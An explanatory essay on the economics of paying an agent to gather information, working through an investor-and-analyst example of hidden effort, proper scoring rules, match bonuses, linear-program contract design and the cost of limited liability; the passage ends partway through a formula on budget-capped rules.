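# Paying an agent to gather information: payment, commitment and what the agent learns

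## The problem, the game and a worked example

People often pay someone else to find things out. An investor hires an analyst to judge whether a project will succeed, a house buyer hires an inspector, and a company may buy research from the provider of an AI agent. The buyer gets a report but can rarely tell from it how much work was done. A forecast of "70% likely to succeed" looks the same whether it took three weeks or three minutes. Economists study this as the problem of delegated expertise, which is how to set terms beforehand so that the person hired finds it worthwhile to investigate properly and report truthfully.

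Economists call the buyer the principal (she) and the hired party the agent (he). As *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) points out, the principal in the usual model hires an agent to produce something, while an expert's job is to learn about the state of the world, meaning some fact that the principal needs and does not know. The difference matters for pay because a salesman who works harder sells more, so his sales are at least a rough guide to his effort. An analyst's effort does not change the chances of the project he is studying. If the project succeeds, that is no evidence that he researched it carefully, and if it fails, he may have warned against it.

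### The investor and the analyst

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses an investor and an analyst to explain the problem. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) works out a very similar case, in which a project either succeeds or fails and an expert can buy a noisy signal about the outcome. The worked example uses simple numbers, which can be read as thousands of dollars.

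The state is whether the project will succeed. Both parties initially believe the probability of success is 1/2, and this shared belief is the prior. If the investor puts her money in, she gains 100 if the project succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If she stays out, she gets 0. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they end up with. Under the prior, the investor's return from investing averages 0, so she is indifferent between investing and staying out.

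The analyst has three options. He can do nothing, at no cost. He can make a quick check, which costs him 2 and is right 70% of the time. Or he can make a thorough check, which costs him 7 and is right 90% of the time. A check produces a signal, good or bad, and "right 90% of the time" means that a project bound to succeed gives a good signal with probability 0.9 and a project bound to fail gives a bad one with probability 0.9. After seeing the signal he revises his probability of success, and the revised figure is his posterior. Bayes' rule gives it. For a good signal from the thorough check:

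P(success | good) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

The posterior equals the accuracy of the check only because the prior is even. If three projects in ten succeeded, the same good signal would give a posterior of 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

The thorough check is worth 40 to the investor on average. Half the time the signal is good, so she invests and earns an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. The other half of the time it is bad, so she stays out and earns nothing. The quick check is worth 20, because she earns an average of only 40 when its signal is good, which is again half the time.

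| What the analyst does | Cost to him | How often he is right | Worth to the investor | Worth minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% (a guess) | 0 | 0 |
| Quick check | 2 | 70% | 20 | 18 |
| Thorough check | 7 | 90% | 40 | 33 |

### What hidden effort does to the bargain

Suppose the investor could watch the analyst work. She would promise him 7 if he makes the thorough check and nothing if he does anything else. The 7 just covers his cost, so he is willing, and she keeps the whole surplus of 33. This is the first best, which is the result the principal could reach if she saw the agent's effort and paid only its cost. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) uses the same benchmark for an agent who can choose almost any kind of study, and the contract that achieves it has the same all-or-nothing form.

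She can't watch the analyst work, so if she promises him a flat fee of 7, he does best by doing nothing, keeping the 7 and writing down whatever he likes. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. Gromb and Martimort add two frictions. The information is soft, meaning that only the agent sees the signal and he can claim to have seen one when he never looked. The agent also has limited liability, meaning that he can never be made to pay the principal.

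Limited liability is a large part of what makes the analyst's advice expensive. Without it, the investor could do what *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts* (Köhler, 2004) describes and sell the project to the analyst. Suppose the analyst pays 33 for the right to invest and keeps every gain and loss. A thorough check then earns him 40 − 7 − 33 = 0 on average, and anything else leaves him worse off, so he checks thoroughly and the investor gets 33. But if a good signal turns out to be wrong, he loses 33 for the project, 7 for the check and 100 on the investment, or 140 in all, so an analyst without that much money can't take the deal.

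With fines and sales ruled out, the principal can only use rewards, and a reward for being right sometimes goes to an agent who guessed. She therefore has to offer more than the work costs. The agent's rent is what he earns above his costs because his effort is hidden. In Gromb and Martimort's model, the rent grows with the cost of the signal and shrinks as the signal gets more precise. It is also larger when the project is likely to succeed to begin with, because an agent who hasn't gathered any information can then recommend it and usually be right.

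### The order of moves

The relationship between the investor and the analyst runs in this order:

1. The investor announces a payment rule, which fixes what she will pay for each combination of report and outcome.
2. The analyst chooses his effort (nothing, quick or thorough) and bears its cost.
3. If he made a check, he sees its signal in private and forms his posterior.
4. He reports to the investor, truthfully or otherwise.
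5. She decides whether to invest.
6. The outcome becomes known, even if she stayed out.
7. She pays him what the rule prescribes.

Whitmeyer and Zhang let the agent reject the contract at the start, or leave after he has learned something but before he reports. In the example he has no reason to do either, as long as he has no better option elsewhere. Accepting can't hurt him, because his pay is never negative and doing nothing is free. Once he has done a check, leaving would only forfeit the reward.

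In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described a market where one firm sets its output first and its rivals adjust to it. The leader's advantage depends on the follower seeing the move and the leader being unable to take it back. If the investor could rewrite the terms after reading the report, the analyst would expect her to, and the announced terms would influence the analyst much less.

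Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, write the hiring problem in exactly this form. In simplified notation, let t(r, ω) be the payment when the report is r and the state turns out to be ω, let c(e) be the cost of effort e, and let u(a, ω) be the principal's gain from decision a. Then:

- the agent chooses e and r to maximise E[t(r, ω)] − c(e);
- the principal chooses t and a to maximise E[u(a, ω) − t(r, ω)], given what the agent will do in answer to t.

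The agent chooses his best response to the payment rule. This response covers both his effort and his reporting, including any plan to lie. The principal solves the game backwards by working out the agent's best response to each rule she might announce, then picking the rule that gives her the best outcome.

### When the agent is indifferent

Sometimes the agent has two best responses, and the principal cares a great deal which one he picks. That description does not specify which he chooses.

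Suppose the investor offers a match bonus of 10, a fixed sum that she pays if the report agrees with the outcome. An analyst who guesses without checking collects it half the time, for an average of 5. The quick check also gives him 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, so he is indifferent between the two. The thorough check gives him only 2, so he won't choose it. The investor prefers the quick check, which leaves her with 20 − 7 = 13 on average. If he guesses, she learns nothing and still pays 5 on average.

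Models usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Game theorists call the resulting solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes it as the most widely used solution concept for Stackelberg games. Chen and colleagues use it to study paying an agent to gather information, as does *Brave New Data* (2026), where the principal commits in advance to wages that are never negative.

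It is mostly reasonable for the principal to assume that the analyst will break ties in her favour, because she can usually ensure this for very little money. If she raises the bonus from 10 to 10.01, the quick check becomes strictly better for the analyst, at an extra cost to her of less than 0.01 on average. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) cites a general result by von Stengel and Zamir that in almost all games with finitely many moves, a leader who can't count on favourable tie-breaking can still get as close as she likes to the payoff she would have had with it.

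But Bulinski and colleagues also prove that when the leader's best commitment is a random mixture of moves, in almost all such games the follower has another best response, equally good for him, that leaves her worse off. Their theorem is about randomised moves and doesn't carry over directly to payment rules, where the principal chooses amounts of money. A similar worry applies to the match bonus, though. At a bonus of 10.01, the analyst prefers checking to guessing by only 0.002, or $2 if the unit is thousands of dollars. If he is lazy or careless enough to pass up that $2, the investor is worse off by about $18,000. The convention is harmless for working out what the best terms are worth, but it is rather optimistic as a guide to the exact bonus to offer a real analyst, and a sensible investor would leave herself some margin.

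### Where the question came from

The question is about forty years old. Whitmeyer and Zhang credit three pioneers from the 1980s: Lambert, Demski and Sappington, and Osband. Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987), published in an accounting journal, gave the subject its name. As *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes their setting, the agent starts with no private knowledge of the state but can acquire some at a cost. In Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), a planner needs a forecast from someone of unknown expertise, who can sharpen it at a constant cost per unit of precision. The planner can verify neither the cost nor the precision, and she wants to minimize the sum of her planning losses and her payments. Computer scientists came to the question much later, through online markets such as crowdsourcing and freelancing. They were interested in proper scoring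 rules (payment rules under which honest probabilities earn the most) and in what a principal can do when she knows very little. In Chen and colleagues' model, for instance, the principal knows neither the agent's costs nor how informative his options are, and has to find good terms by hiring him repeatedly. By Liu and Saona's account, the models now differ widely in what the agent gets to choose, which may be whether to look at a single signal, how many samples to collect, or the entire design of the study.

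### What a designer has to settle first

To work out a payment, the principal first needs to know what she will be able to observe, and the models differ widely on this. Chen and colleagues let her see which level of effort the agent chose, but not how costly it was for him. In *Brave New Data*, the agent's findings are hard evidence, which he can withhold. Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, go further and make the findings public, but the principal can't see the agent's effort. A home inspector's test results, for example, are difficult to misreport, but the buyer can't see how carefully he inspected. In Gromb and Martimort's model, the principal normally learns whether the project was any good only if she goes ahead with it.

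Even when the outcome can be observed, it may not be possible to base pay on it. The house buyer may well find out that the roof leaks, but perhaps years later and only in very heavy rain, which is too late for the inspector's contract. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, baseball scouts earn a bonus when a prospect they recommended makes the team, so their pay depends on the club's own decision. According to Köhler, pay must at least depend on both the agent's report and something correlated with the state. For example, if the investor bases pay on the report alone, the analyst makes whichever report pays best. If she pays a bonus for success alone, he collects it half the time whether or not he has looked at anything. Only the match between his report and the outcome is evidence of his work.

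The designer must also specify who can commit, and to what. The principal may be able to commit to a payment rule, and perhaps to how she will use the report. Chade and Kovrijnykh find cases where she gains by committing to a lottery over whether to buy, even though she would prefer to buy for certain after good news. The agent may or may not be free to quit partway through. In the example, the investor sees only the report and the outcome, and she can base the payment on both. She must follow the payment rule she announced but is free to choose whether to invest, and the analyst is not committed to anything.

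## Predicting what the agent will learn under given terms

To choose good terms, the investor needs to know what the analyst would do under any terms she might announce. He might do no work, do a smaller study than she wants, or do the right study and misreport it.

### The problem on two levels

The earlier model from Chen and colleagues is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another inside it. The principal has to solve the agent's problem again for every payment rule she considers. This is very hard because the agent chooses a reporting plan as well as one of a few effort levels. The plan specifies what he will report for each belief he might end up with, and he could pair any belief with any report. Chen and colleagues call the program computationally intractable in this form.

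The principal in this model can see the agent's effort but not its cost. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) gives examples of how this could happen. A company that hires a market researcher could require him to host his questionnaire on its website, or it could send trusted employees out with his street interviewers. It would then know his method but not his costs. Seeing the method helps a principal who is learning about the agent over repeated hirings, but it doesn't change the agent's best response to a given rule, because his pay still depends only on the report and the outcome. The same program therefore applies to the investor, who can't see the analyst's effort at all.

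### Why the principal can stick to honest rules

Suppose the investor asks for a probability of success, r, and pays more the closer it is to the outcome, x, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If she pays 20 × (1 − |r − x|), an analyst who believes that success is 70% likely earns 11.6 on average by reporting 0.7, and 14 by reporting 1. He does best by rounding every belief to 0 or 1, so the investor can't tell a 70% belief from a 90% one.

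She could do the rounding for him. She asks for his true probability, treats anything above 1/2 as a 1 and anything below as a 0, and pays by the old formula. The analyst no longer gains by lying. He earns exactly what he earned before, so he also chooses the same study as before, and the investor now learns his actual belief. (The new rule is just a match bonus of 20.)

Chen and colleagues prove that this trick always works. Their result is a version of the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson published in 1979. For any payment rule t, let r\*(p) be the agent's best report at belief p, and define a new rule t′(p, ω) = t(r\*(p), ω), where ω is the state. If an agent with belief p claims to have belief p′ instead, the new rule pays him what the old rule paid for the report r\*(p′). He could have made that report under the old rule, and it was no better for him than r\*(p),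 so honesty is now at least as good as any lie. His expected pay at each belief is unchanged, so he chooses the same effort. The principal's decision is at least as good as before, because she sees p itself.

A payment rule with this property is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other report pays worse than the truth. By the lemma, some proper rule is at least as good for the principal as any other rule, so she can ignore all the rest. Let G(p) be an honest agent's expected pay at belief p, and let U(p) be the most that the principal can expect to gain from her decision at that belief. The program becomes:

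- the principal chooses a proper rule to maximise the average of U(p) − G(p) under the study e\*,
- given that e\* maximises the average of G(p) minus the cost of effort, c(e).

The agent now chooses only among effort levels, and the analyst has three. For each level, the investor can find the payment rules that make it the analyst's best response, then pick the rule that is best for her. The conditions are linear in the payments, so a computer can solve each case quickly.

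A proper rule may leave the agent indifferent between the truth and a lie, which is a small gap in the argument. Under the match bonus, for instance, an analyst who believes 0.7 earns the same whether he reports 0.7 or 0.9. Chen and colleagues assume he tells the truth and note that mixing in a tiny amount of any strictly proper rule makes honesty strictly better.

### From a payment rule to a curve

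As *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out, any proper rule elicits the agent's belief truthfully once he has formed it, but not every proper rule motivates him to gather better information. Even a flat fee is proper in the weak sense, since the analyst can't earn more by lying. To predict whether the analyst will study, the investor must look at how the analyst's expected pay varies with his belief.

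An analyst who reports, say, 0.7 is paid one sum if the project succeeds and another if it fails. Plotted against the probability he actually assigns to success, his expected pay is a straight line joining those two sums. Every other report gives him another line. An analyst with belief p picks the report whose line is highest at p, so his highest expected pay at each belief is the upper edge of all the lines together, which is the curve G. This curve is always convex, meaning that it may bend upwards but never downwards.

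Any convex curve can also be turned back into a proper rule. If the analyst reports r, the investor pays him according to the straight line that touches the curve at r. Writing G′(r) for the slope there, she pays:

- G(r) + (1 − r) G′(r) if the project succeeds,
- G(r) − r G′(r) if it fails.

An analyst whose belief is r gets G(r) on average if he reports r. If he reports something else, his average payment is given by the line that touches the curve of G at that report, and at r this line is no higher than the curve. Limited liability requires that neither payment be negative.

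This description of proper rules goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy (1956) and the statistician Leonard Savage (1971). *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) shows that it also covers menus of contracts. If a principal offers a menu and lets the agent pick a contract after his study, his choice reveals something about his belief, just as a report would. Each contract is a line, and the whole menu is again a convex curve.

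The value of a study to the agent can now be read off the curve. If he does nothing, his belief stays at the prior and he earns the height of the curve there. If he studies, he ends up at one of several posteriors and earns the height of the curve at that one. So:

value of a study to the agent = average of G at the posteriors − G at the prior

The agent studies only if doing so raises his expected payment by at least his cost of studying. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) use this increase in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* to measure how strongly a rule encourages effort.

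For a study with two possible results, a straight line can be drawn between the points on the curve at the two posteriors. The study's value to the agent is the height of that line above the curve at the prior. This height depends only on how the curve bends between the posteriors. If the curve is straight there, the line lies on top of it and the study is worth nothing to the agent, however steep the curve is.

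This relies on the posteriors averaging out to the prior, which they do whenever the study doesn't affect the state. Chen and colleagues also allow for studies that do affect it, such as when an analyst's published research moves the share price he is forecasting. The average belief can then depend on his effort, so even a straight, sloping curve may give him a reason to work.

### Four payment rules for the analyst

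The investor might consider four simple rules: a flat fee, a share of the gains, a match bonus and a quadratic scoring rule. The table shows the analyst's average pay minus his cost under each rule, assuming he makes the best report he can.

| Payment rule | Nothing | Quick check | Thorough check | His best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee F | F | F − 2 | F − 7 | Nothing |
| Share s of gains | 50s | 50s − 2 | 50s − 7 | Nothing, and recommend investing |
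| Match bonus b | 0.5b | 0.7b − 2 | 0.9b − 7 | Quick check from b = 10, thorough from b = 25 |
| Quadratic rule, scale k | 0.75k | 0.79k − 2 | 0.91k − 7 | Thorough check from k = 43.75 |

With a flat fee, the curve is a horizontal line. A larger fee from the investor only raises the line, so it doesn't change what the agent learns.

An analyst who gets a share of the gains but none of the losses has no reason to study the project, even though he profits only when the investor does. Suppose she follows his recommendation and pays him a fraction s of the 100 she makes if the project succeeds. If he makes the thorough check and reports it honestly, he recommends a successful project 45% of the time and earns 45s on average. If he recommends investing without looking, he earns 50s on average. Honest work lowers his pay because it sometimes leads him to reject a project that would have succeeded.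 Even after a bad signal from the thorough check, he would rather recommend the project, since that gives him a one-in-ten chance of being paid and rejecting it gives him none. His curve is the straight line 100s × p, so no study is worth anything to him at any share. An investor who understands this will ignore his advice, and then neither of them gains from the arrangement.

Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, find the same problem in venture capital firms, where junior staff screen deals for senior partners. Paying junior staff only for successful investments encourages them to recommend investing even after a bad signal. Keppo and Li propose rewarding them both for recommending deals that succeed and for advising against deals that later do badly. The firm can often find out how a rejected company did, because a competing firm invests in it or it goes public.

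Another remedy is to give the analyst a share of what the investor ends up with. Suppose she starts with 100, which becomes 200 if she invests and the project succeeds, 0 if she invests and it fails, and stays at 100 if she keeps out. He gets a fraction s of the final sum, so bad advice now costs him something, although he never has to pay her. Without checking, he earns 100s on average whatever he recommends. The quick check raises this to 120s and the thorough check to 140s, so he makes the quick check once his share reaches 10% and the thorough one once it reaches 25%. This works but is expensive, because he would collect most of that money even if he did no research. In Keppo and Li's own numerical example, the firm's best share induces 75% accuracy, while its best bonus for recommendations that match an extreme return induces 100%.

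Under the match bonus, the analyst names whichever outcome he thinks more likely and is right with that probability, so his expected bonus plotted against his belief is a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at 1/2. The quick check raises his expected bonus by 0.2b, so it breaks even at the bonus of 10 worked out earlier. The thorough check adds another 0.2b and costs another 5, so he does it once b reaches 25.

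The quadratic rule pays k[1 − (r − x)²], where r − x is the error. It is strictly proper, so an analyst with belief p does best to report it honestly, which earns him k(1 − p + p²) on average. This is 0.75k at the prior, 0.79k after the quick check and 0.91k after the thorough one. The thorough check is worth 0.16k to him and beats doing nothing once k passes 43.75. The quick check is worth only 0.04k, which doesn't cover its cost until k reaches 50, and by then he prefers the thorough check. So the investor can't get him to choose the quick check with a quadratic rule, whatever the value of k.

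The two curves differ because the analyst's reward is proportional to how far his belief moves from the prior under the match bonus, and to the square of that distance under the quadratic rule. The quick check moves his belief by 0.2 in one direction or the other, and the thorough check moves it by 0.4. The thorough check is therefore worth twice as much as the quick one under the match bonus and four times as much under the quadratic rule. It costs 3.5 times as much, so the quick check is the better value under the match bonus and the thorough check is the better value under the quadratic rule.

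Squaring also means that small improvements in belief earn the analyst almost nothing. With the same maximum payment, the quadratic rule gives the analyst a fifth as much incentive as the match bonus to make the quick check, and two fifths as much to make the thorough check. Li and colleagues prove that as the information on offer becomes weaker, the quadratic rule's incentive can shrink towards zero as a fraction of the best available. A rule may therefore be quite poor at getting anyone to do research even if it is excellent at getting honest forecasts.

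### When the prior is uneven

The match bonus works well here partly because the prior is exactly at the bottom of the V. Suppose instead that only three projects in ten succeed. An analyst who always says "failure" is then right 70% of the time without looking. The quick check is also right 70% of the time, so no match bonus will lead him to make it. The quick check's posteriors are 0.5 and about 0.16, and the V is straight between them. The thorough check is still worth something to him, but he will make it only if the bonus is at least 35.

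The investor can fix this by moving the bottom of the V to the prior. Papireddygari and Waggoner do this with a pair of bets, one that pays only after success and one that pays only after failure, scaled so that an agent who hasn't studied is indifferent between them. With bonuses of 28 for correctly predicting success and 12 for correctly predicting failure, a guess earns 8.4 on average either way. The quick check is now worth 3.36 to the analyst and costs him 2, while the thorough check is worth 6.72 and costs 7, so he makes the quick check.

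A quadratic rule doesn't need this adjustment, because its curve bends everywhere, so any informative study raises the agent's expected payment at least a little. This makes the rule useful to a principal who doesn't know the agent's prior or who wants a single rule for many agents. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* gives the example of a teacher who pays students to grade assignments, when each student may learn something different by working hard.

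### Checking a rule before announcing it

The safest way to predict the agent's response is to write out everything he could do:

1. List every effort level and its cost, including no work at all.
2. For each one, list the signals he might see, how likely they are, and the posterior each would give him.
3. At each posterior, work out his expected pay from every report he could make, and keep the highest. For "no work, best guess", do this at the prior.
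4. Average over the signals and subtract the cost.
5. Compare the totals. The largest is the prediction, and the gap to the next one is the margin for error.

The third step is to check whether the analyst would gain by lying. With two signals and two possible reports, the analyst has four reporting plans: tell the truth, say the opposite, always recommend investing, or always recommend passing. Keppo and Li write the agent's pay as the maximum over these four plans. They show that the designer can ignore the reversed plan if she has labelled the reports sensibly. A rule fails if it makes some fixed recommendation as profitable as studying and telling the truth.

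It is easy to forget to compare the check the investor wants with every alternative. Suppose she wants the thorough check and offers a match bonus of 20. She works out that the analyst would net 11 from the thorough check and 10 from guessing without a check, so she expects him to be thorough. But he would net 12 from the quick check, so he makes that one instead. At any bonus between 17.5 and 25, the thorough check nets him more than guessing, but the quick check nets him more still.

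The mistake hurts her if it leads her to the wrong decision. With the original payoffs, she should invest after a good signal from either check, so she decides correctly but overestimates how much she will earn. If a failure cost her 300 instead of 100, she would invest after a good signal expecting to make 60 on average, but she would lose 20 on average because the probability of success is 0.7, not the 0.9 she believes.

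The analyst may also have options that she hasn't thought of. For example, he could make the quick check twice, and a third time only if the first two disagree. If the errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, at an average cost of 4.84. At a bonus of 25, this leaves him with 14.76, less than the 15.5 he gets from either a single quick check or the thorough check. He therefore wouldn't choose it here, but he would if the quick check were somewhat cheaper.

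At exactly 25, the analyst is indifferent between the two single checks. The investor can break the tie by adding a small quadratic payment with k = 1. The thorough check is then worth 0.12 more to the analyst than the quick one, and he strictly prefers to report his true probability. This adds less than 1 to the investor's average payment.

### What a missed deviation looks like

If the investor has overlooked something, the reports will often show it, but how depends on the payment rule. If she pays a share of the gains, the analyst recommends investing every time. If she pays a match bonus, an analyst who guesses still gives confident-looking answers, and she finds out only when half of them turn out to be wrong, which may take many projects.

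Under a strictly proper rule, an analyst who hasn't looked and believes 0.5 is paid best on average for reporting 0.5. If the quadratic rule has a scale of 40, for example, he does no work and reports 0.5 every time. He could hide this by reporting 0.9, but that would lower his average payment by 6.4. If he made a smaller study than the investor wanted, she would see reports of 0.3 and 0.7 where she expected 0.1 and 0.9. She has to judge his work by how spread out the reports are, because honest reports average out to the prior whether or not he worked. In real research, a careful study can also be inconclusive, so a single report near the prior is weak evidence of shirking, while a long run of them is much stronger evidence.

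Li and colleagues took up the subject because the usual scoring rules had failed in their peer grading, where students mark each other's work and earn credit for matching the teaching staff's marks. To see why a quadratic rule would work badly there, suppose marks run from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A student who gives every paper 0.8 without reading it scores 0.99 out of 1 on average. Perfect marking would earn him only 0.01 more, so he won't read the papers unless doing so takes almost no effort.

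## Finding the cheapest payment that buys the study you want

The investor can now predict what the analyst will do under any rule. To choose a rule, she first finds the least she must pay, on average, to get each effort level, and then picks the level that leaves her the most. Whitmeyer and Zhang split the problem the same way. Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, credits Grossman and Hart with using this split in 1983 for the general problem of paying an agent whose effort is hidden.

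### The linear program

The first step is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The unknowns here are the payments t(s, ω), one for each report s and state ω. Let P(s, ω | e) be the probability that effort e produces signal s and the state turns out to be ω, and let c(e) again be the cost of effort. To buy effort e\*, the principal minimises

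Σ P(s, ω | e\*) t(s, ω)

subject to two kinds of condition:

- no payment is negative;
- for every effort level e, and every plan ρ for turning signals into reports, Σ P(s, ω | e\*) t(s, ω) − c(e\*) ≥ Σ P(s, ω | e) t(ρ(s), ω) − c(e).

With ten signals and ten possible reports, she can cover all ten billion reporting plans with a hundred conditions. For each signal, she adds one unknown for the agent's best expected pay after that signal, and requires it to be at least as large as his expected pay from each report. She doesn't need a separate condition to make him accept the job, since accepting can't hurt him.

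For the thorough check there are four payments, since the analyst can report "good" or "bad" and the project can succeed or fail. The investor should pay nothing for a wrong report. Wrong reports are more common after less work, so paying for them would cost her money and weaken the incentive. That leaves x, the bonus for correctly predicting success, and y, the bonus for correctly predicting failure. The analyst collects each of them with probability 0.45 after the thorough check and 0.35 after the quick one. She minimises 0.45x + 0.45y subject to:

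- 0.1x + 0.1y ≥ 5, so that the thorough check beats the quick one;
- 0.45y − 0.05x ≥ 7, so that it beats always saying "good";
- 0.45x − 0.05y ≥ 7, so that it beats always saying "bad".

The first condition requires the two bonuses to add up to at least 50, so the average payment is at least 22.5. Any split of the 50 with both bonuses between 19 and 31 meets the other conditions. The even split, a match bonus of 25, gives the widest margin against guessing.

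The same calculation for the quick check gives a match bonus of 10, and the second step is then a comparison of profits.

| Study | Match bonus | Average payment | Analyst's rent | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick check | 10 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Thorough check | 25 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 17.5 |

The investor pays for the thorough check. The surplus is 33, the same as when she could watch the analyst work, but the analyst now gets nearly half of it.

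### Why no other rule is cheaper

The program above allowed only two reports. A rule with more reports cannot do better, as a short argument using the curve of the analyst's expected pay shows.

Let m₁ be the slope of his line when he believes success is 90% likely. At belief 0 this line equals his payment after a failure, which can't be negative, so at belief 0.9 he earns at least 0.9m₁. Let m₂ be the downward slope of his line at belief 0.1. At belief 1 that line equals his payment after a success, which can't be negative either, so at belief 0.1 he earns at least 0.9m₂. The two beliefs are equally likely after the thorough check, so his average pay is at least 0.9m, where m is the average of m₁ and m₂.

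Suppose he makes only the quick check and is at 0.7. He could still send the report meant for 0.9, so his pay is at most 0.2m₁ lower than it would be at 0.9. Likewise, his pay at 0.3 is at most 0.2m₂ lower than at 0.1. The thorough check therefore raises his average pay by at most 0.2m over the quick one. It also costs him an extra 5, so he will make it only if 0.2m is at least 5. This means m must be at least 25 and his average pay at least 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, which is exactly what the match bonus of 25 costs.

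The quadratic rule is far more expensive. It needs a scale of 43.75 to buy the thorough check, so the investor pays 39.8 on average and keeps 0.2. The analyst could earn most of that without doing any work, since reporting 1/2 every time pays 32.8. The investor could save money by accepting only the reports 0.1 and 0.9, subtracting the lowest payment from every payment and then shrinking the scale, but the result would be a match bonus of 25.

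### The shortcut and the stakes

Although the analyst never chooses the quick check, its availability makes the thorough one more expensive. Without the quick check, a match bonus of 17.5 would be enough to get him to choose the thorough check over guessing. The average payment would be 15.75 and the investor would keep 24.25. She would therefore pay up to 6.75 to remove the quick check, perhaps by insisting on a method that has no quick version. Whitmeyer and Zhang note that, in general, giving the agent fewer studies to choose from makes the remaining ones cheaper to buy, because he has fewer ways to deviate.

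Hidden effort can also change which study gets done. Suppose the investor stands to gain or lose V instead of 100, so that the thorough check is worth 0.4V to her and the quick check 0.2V. If she could see the analyst's effort, she would buy the quick check once V passed 10 and the thorough check once it passed 25. When she can't, she buys the quick check only once V passes 35 and the thorough check only once it passes 77.5. If V is 60, for example, the thorough check would leave her 1.5 and the quick check 5, so she buys the quick check. It creates a surplus of 10, while the thorough check would have created 17.

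### What limited liability costs

The analyst's rent of 15.5 comes from the condition that no payment may be negative. Suppose instead that he could take a 25% share of the investor's gains and losses. The thorough check would earn him 10 on average and cost him 7, while the quick check would earn him 5 and cost him 2. Either way he nets 3, so 25% is just enough to make him willing to do the thorough check. The investor keeps 75% of 40, which is 30.

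The problem is that he owes her 25 whenever he recommends a project that fails. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) describes the same problem for a financial adviser who buys a fraction of a firm for a fixed fee. If prices fall, the adviser's contract payment is negative, and limited liability makes it unenforceable.

The investor can repair the contract by paying him an extra 25 whenever the project fails, whatever he recommended. This doesn't affect his incentives, because he has no influence over whether it fails. He now gets 25 if he recommends a project that succeeds or rejects one that would have failed, and nothing otherwise, which is the match bonus of 25. The repair costs her 12.5 on average, which is the whole difference between 30 and 17.5. In *Contracts for acquiring information*, the best contract also combines a fraction of the output with an adjustment that depends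 only on the state, and adds a further distortion where the liability limit constrains the payments.

If the analyst has some money of his own, the investor can do better by charging him a fee. A fee lowers all his payments equally, so he still prefers the thorough check, and he will accept any fee up to his rent of 15.5. With a fee of 15.5 and a match bonus of 25, he gains 9.5 when he is right and loses 15.5 when he is wrong. His average gain is 7, which is what the check costs him, so the investor gets the full 33. Selling him the project for 33 also gives her the first best, as shown earlier, but he must then be able to bear a much larger loss.

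| Contract | Most he can owe | Investor's profit | Analyst's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule, scale 43.75 | 0 | 0.2 | 32.8 |
| 25% of the investor's final sum | 0 | 5 | 28 |
| Match bonus of 25 | 0 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| 25% of gains and losses | 25 | 30 | 3 |
| Match bonus of 25, fee of 15.5 | 15.5 | 33 | 0 |
| Sale of the project for 33 | 133 | 33 | 0 |

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove a general version of this. If the agent is risk neutral and not protected by limited liability, the principal can buy any study at its first-best cost, as long as the study never leaves the agent completely certain. They also show that this holds when the agent can walk away after learning something. It fails when the agent is risk averse, a case covered in a later section.

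This is surprising because selling the project to the analyst fails if he can do his research before deciding whether to buy. He walks away after a bad signal, so the investor collects her 33 only half the time and makes 16.5 on average, less than the match bonus would have left her. But if he instead gains 9.5 for being right and loses 15.5 for being wrong, he has no reason to leave after a check, because he expects to gain 7 by reporting after the thorough check and 2 after the quick one. In the usual problem of paying for output, an agent who can leave after seeing the result earns a rent, just as he would under limited liability. A principal who is buying information can avoid paying that rent by shifting payments from one state to another.

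The principal must check that the agent will run the study she wants, not only that he will sign. In an example from Whitmeyer and Zhang, the prior is 3/5 and the principal wants a study that moves the agent's belief to 1/4 or 3/4. The agent is just willing to accept her contract, but he does better by choosing a study that moves his belief to about 0.52 or 0.77. He then reports if the result is high and leaves for his other job if it is low.

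A good alternative job also reduces the rent. If the analyst could earn 15.5 elsewhere, the investor would have to pay him 22.5 even if she could watch him work. The match bonus already gives him that, so limited liability costs her nothing. With two states, Whitmeyer and Zhang find exactly how good the agent's alternative must be, relative to his cost of learning, for the principal to reach the first best without ever fining him.

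### When the budget has a ceiling

The investor has so far been trying to spend as little as possible on average. A teacher who gives students marks for careful grading has no reason to be sparing with them, but she can't give more than full marks. Li and colleagues analyze this case. Payments must lie between 0 and 1, the agent either carries out one given study or does nothing, and the designer wants the largest possible gap between the agent's expected pay with and without the study.

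The best rule gives a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at the prior. To see why, take any other convex curve that respects the ceiling, and draw one straight line from its height at the prior to its left end and another to its right end. A convex curve never rises above such lines, so the V pays at least as much at every posterior and the same at the prior. It is also less steep than the original at both ends, so it too respects the ceiling. Li and colleagues calculate the gap for the best V as

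E[max(r − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ)

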